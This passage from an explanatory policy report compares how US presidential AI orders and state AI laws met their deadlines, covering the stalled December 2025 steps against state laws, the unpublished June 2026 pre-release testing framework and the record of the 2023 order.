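- Commerce was also to set conditions linking federal broadband money to states' AI laws.

By 24 April, 44 days after the deadline, none of the three had been publicly completed. The Federal Trade Commission told Axios that its statement would come very soon. Axios noted that the assignments were hard to complete on such a tight timeline because the agencies needed new policies that would stand up in court.

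One late step can also delay the next. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI, but its 90-day period would start only once the Commerce Department had identified the state laws it considered onerous. As long as Commerce was late, the commission had no deadline. Meanwhile, companies had to prepare for state laws without knowing which ones the federal government would challenge.

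The order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the White House said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its deadline, but wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it.

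Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand, which is decent evidence that the document existed. The order classifies the tests of models' hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models are covered. Publishing either could help an attacker or a company trying to stay just under the limit. The order doesn't classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

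The White House set this deadline, did the work and announced that it had succeeded. Outsiders can't tell whether it delivered in substance or only in form. The best sign of substance would be a model that government testers received before its release and that came out later or safer as a result. In the autumn, leading developers and the White House also agreed on a separate nonbinding pact that includes independent audits. According to Duball, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said at the time that the companies would still have to make those commitments more specific.

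### How the 2023 order compares

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained 150 separate requirements, by Stanford University researchers' count, many of them due within 90, 180 or 270 days. At each of these milestones, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task on time. A year after the order, it reported more than 100 completed actions.

Outsiders could check only part of the White House's account. The Stanford team kept a public tracker and couldn't confirm from published sources that some of the early tasks listed as done had been completed. In 2024, Congress's auditors at GAO examined 13 requirements on management and staffing and found that the agencies had fully carried out all of them. This supports the White House's account for those tasks, which were among the simpler ones, such as setting up councils and appointing officials.

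The Biden administration's better record of meeting dates at least partly reflects the kind of tasks it set. Many were reports, guidelines and plans that an agency could finish on its own, while the late steps of the December 2025 order were meant to withstand opposition from the states. The one early success under that order, creating a task force, was the same sort of task that GAO had found agencies completing in 2024. Regular public milestones may also have helped the Biden-era agencies, because a late agency would have spoiled an announcement by the president's staff.

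Agencies never finished some of the harder work under the 2023 order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule that would have required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order and its deadlines at any time, and a task that takes more than a year or two may still be unfinished when the president who set it leaves office.

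### Three kinds of date side by side

| Date | Who set it | What was due | Who checked | What a miss could bring | What was delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 1 January 2026 | California's legislature | Safety frameworks, then reports | The Attorney General and watchdog groups | Up to $1 million per violation | Frameworks from the main developers, with few new promises |
| Colorado's AI law, 1 February 2026 | Colorado's legislature | Care and assessments for high-risk systems | The Attorney General, once it applied | Nothing, because the date moved | A narrower law, due 1 January 2027 |
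| New York City's hiring law, 1 January 2023 | The city council | Published bias audits | A city department, students and the State Comptroller | Fines of up to $1,500 | Audits from 18 of 391 employers, some of them exempt |
| December 2025 order, 11 March 2026 | The president | Three steps against state AI laws | Reporters | Bad press | None by 24 April |
| June 2026 order, summer 2026 | The president | A voluntary testing framework | The White House | Bad press | Reported complete, unpublished |
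| 2023 order, various dates | The president | About 150 tasks | The White House, and GAO and Stanford in part | Bad press | Most early tasks, then revoked |

SB 53 and the 2023 order both produced documents on time, and in both cases those bound could finish the task by writing something themselves. Tasks that required settled rules, the agreement of others or a change in how a business operates were completed late or in a weaker form, whoever had set the deadline. The size of the penalty doesn't explain the difference, since SB 53 carried the threat of a fine and the 2023 order did not.

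Deadlines set by law still have an advantage over those set by the president because a court can get involved. California could compel OpenAI to answer questions, and the Comptroller could reopen files that a city department had closed. Nobody outside the White House has similar power over the June 2026 framework.
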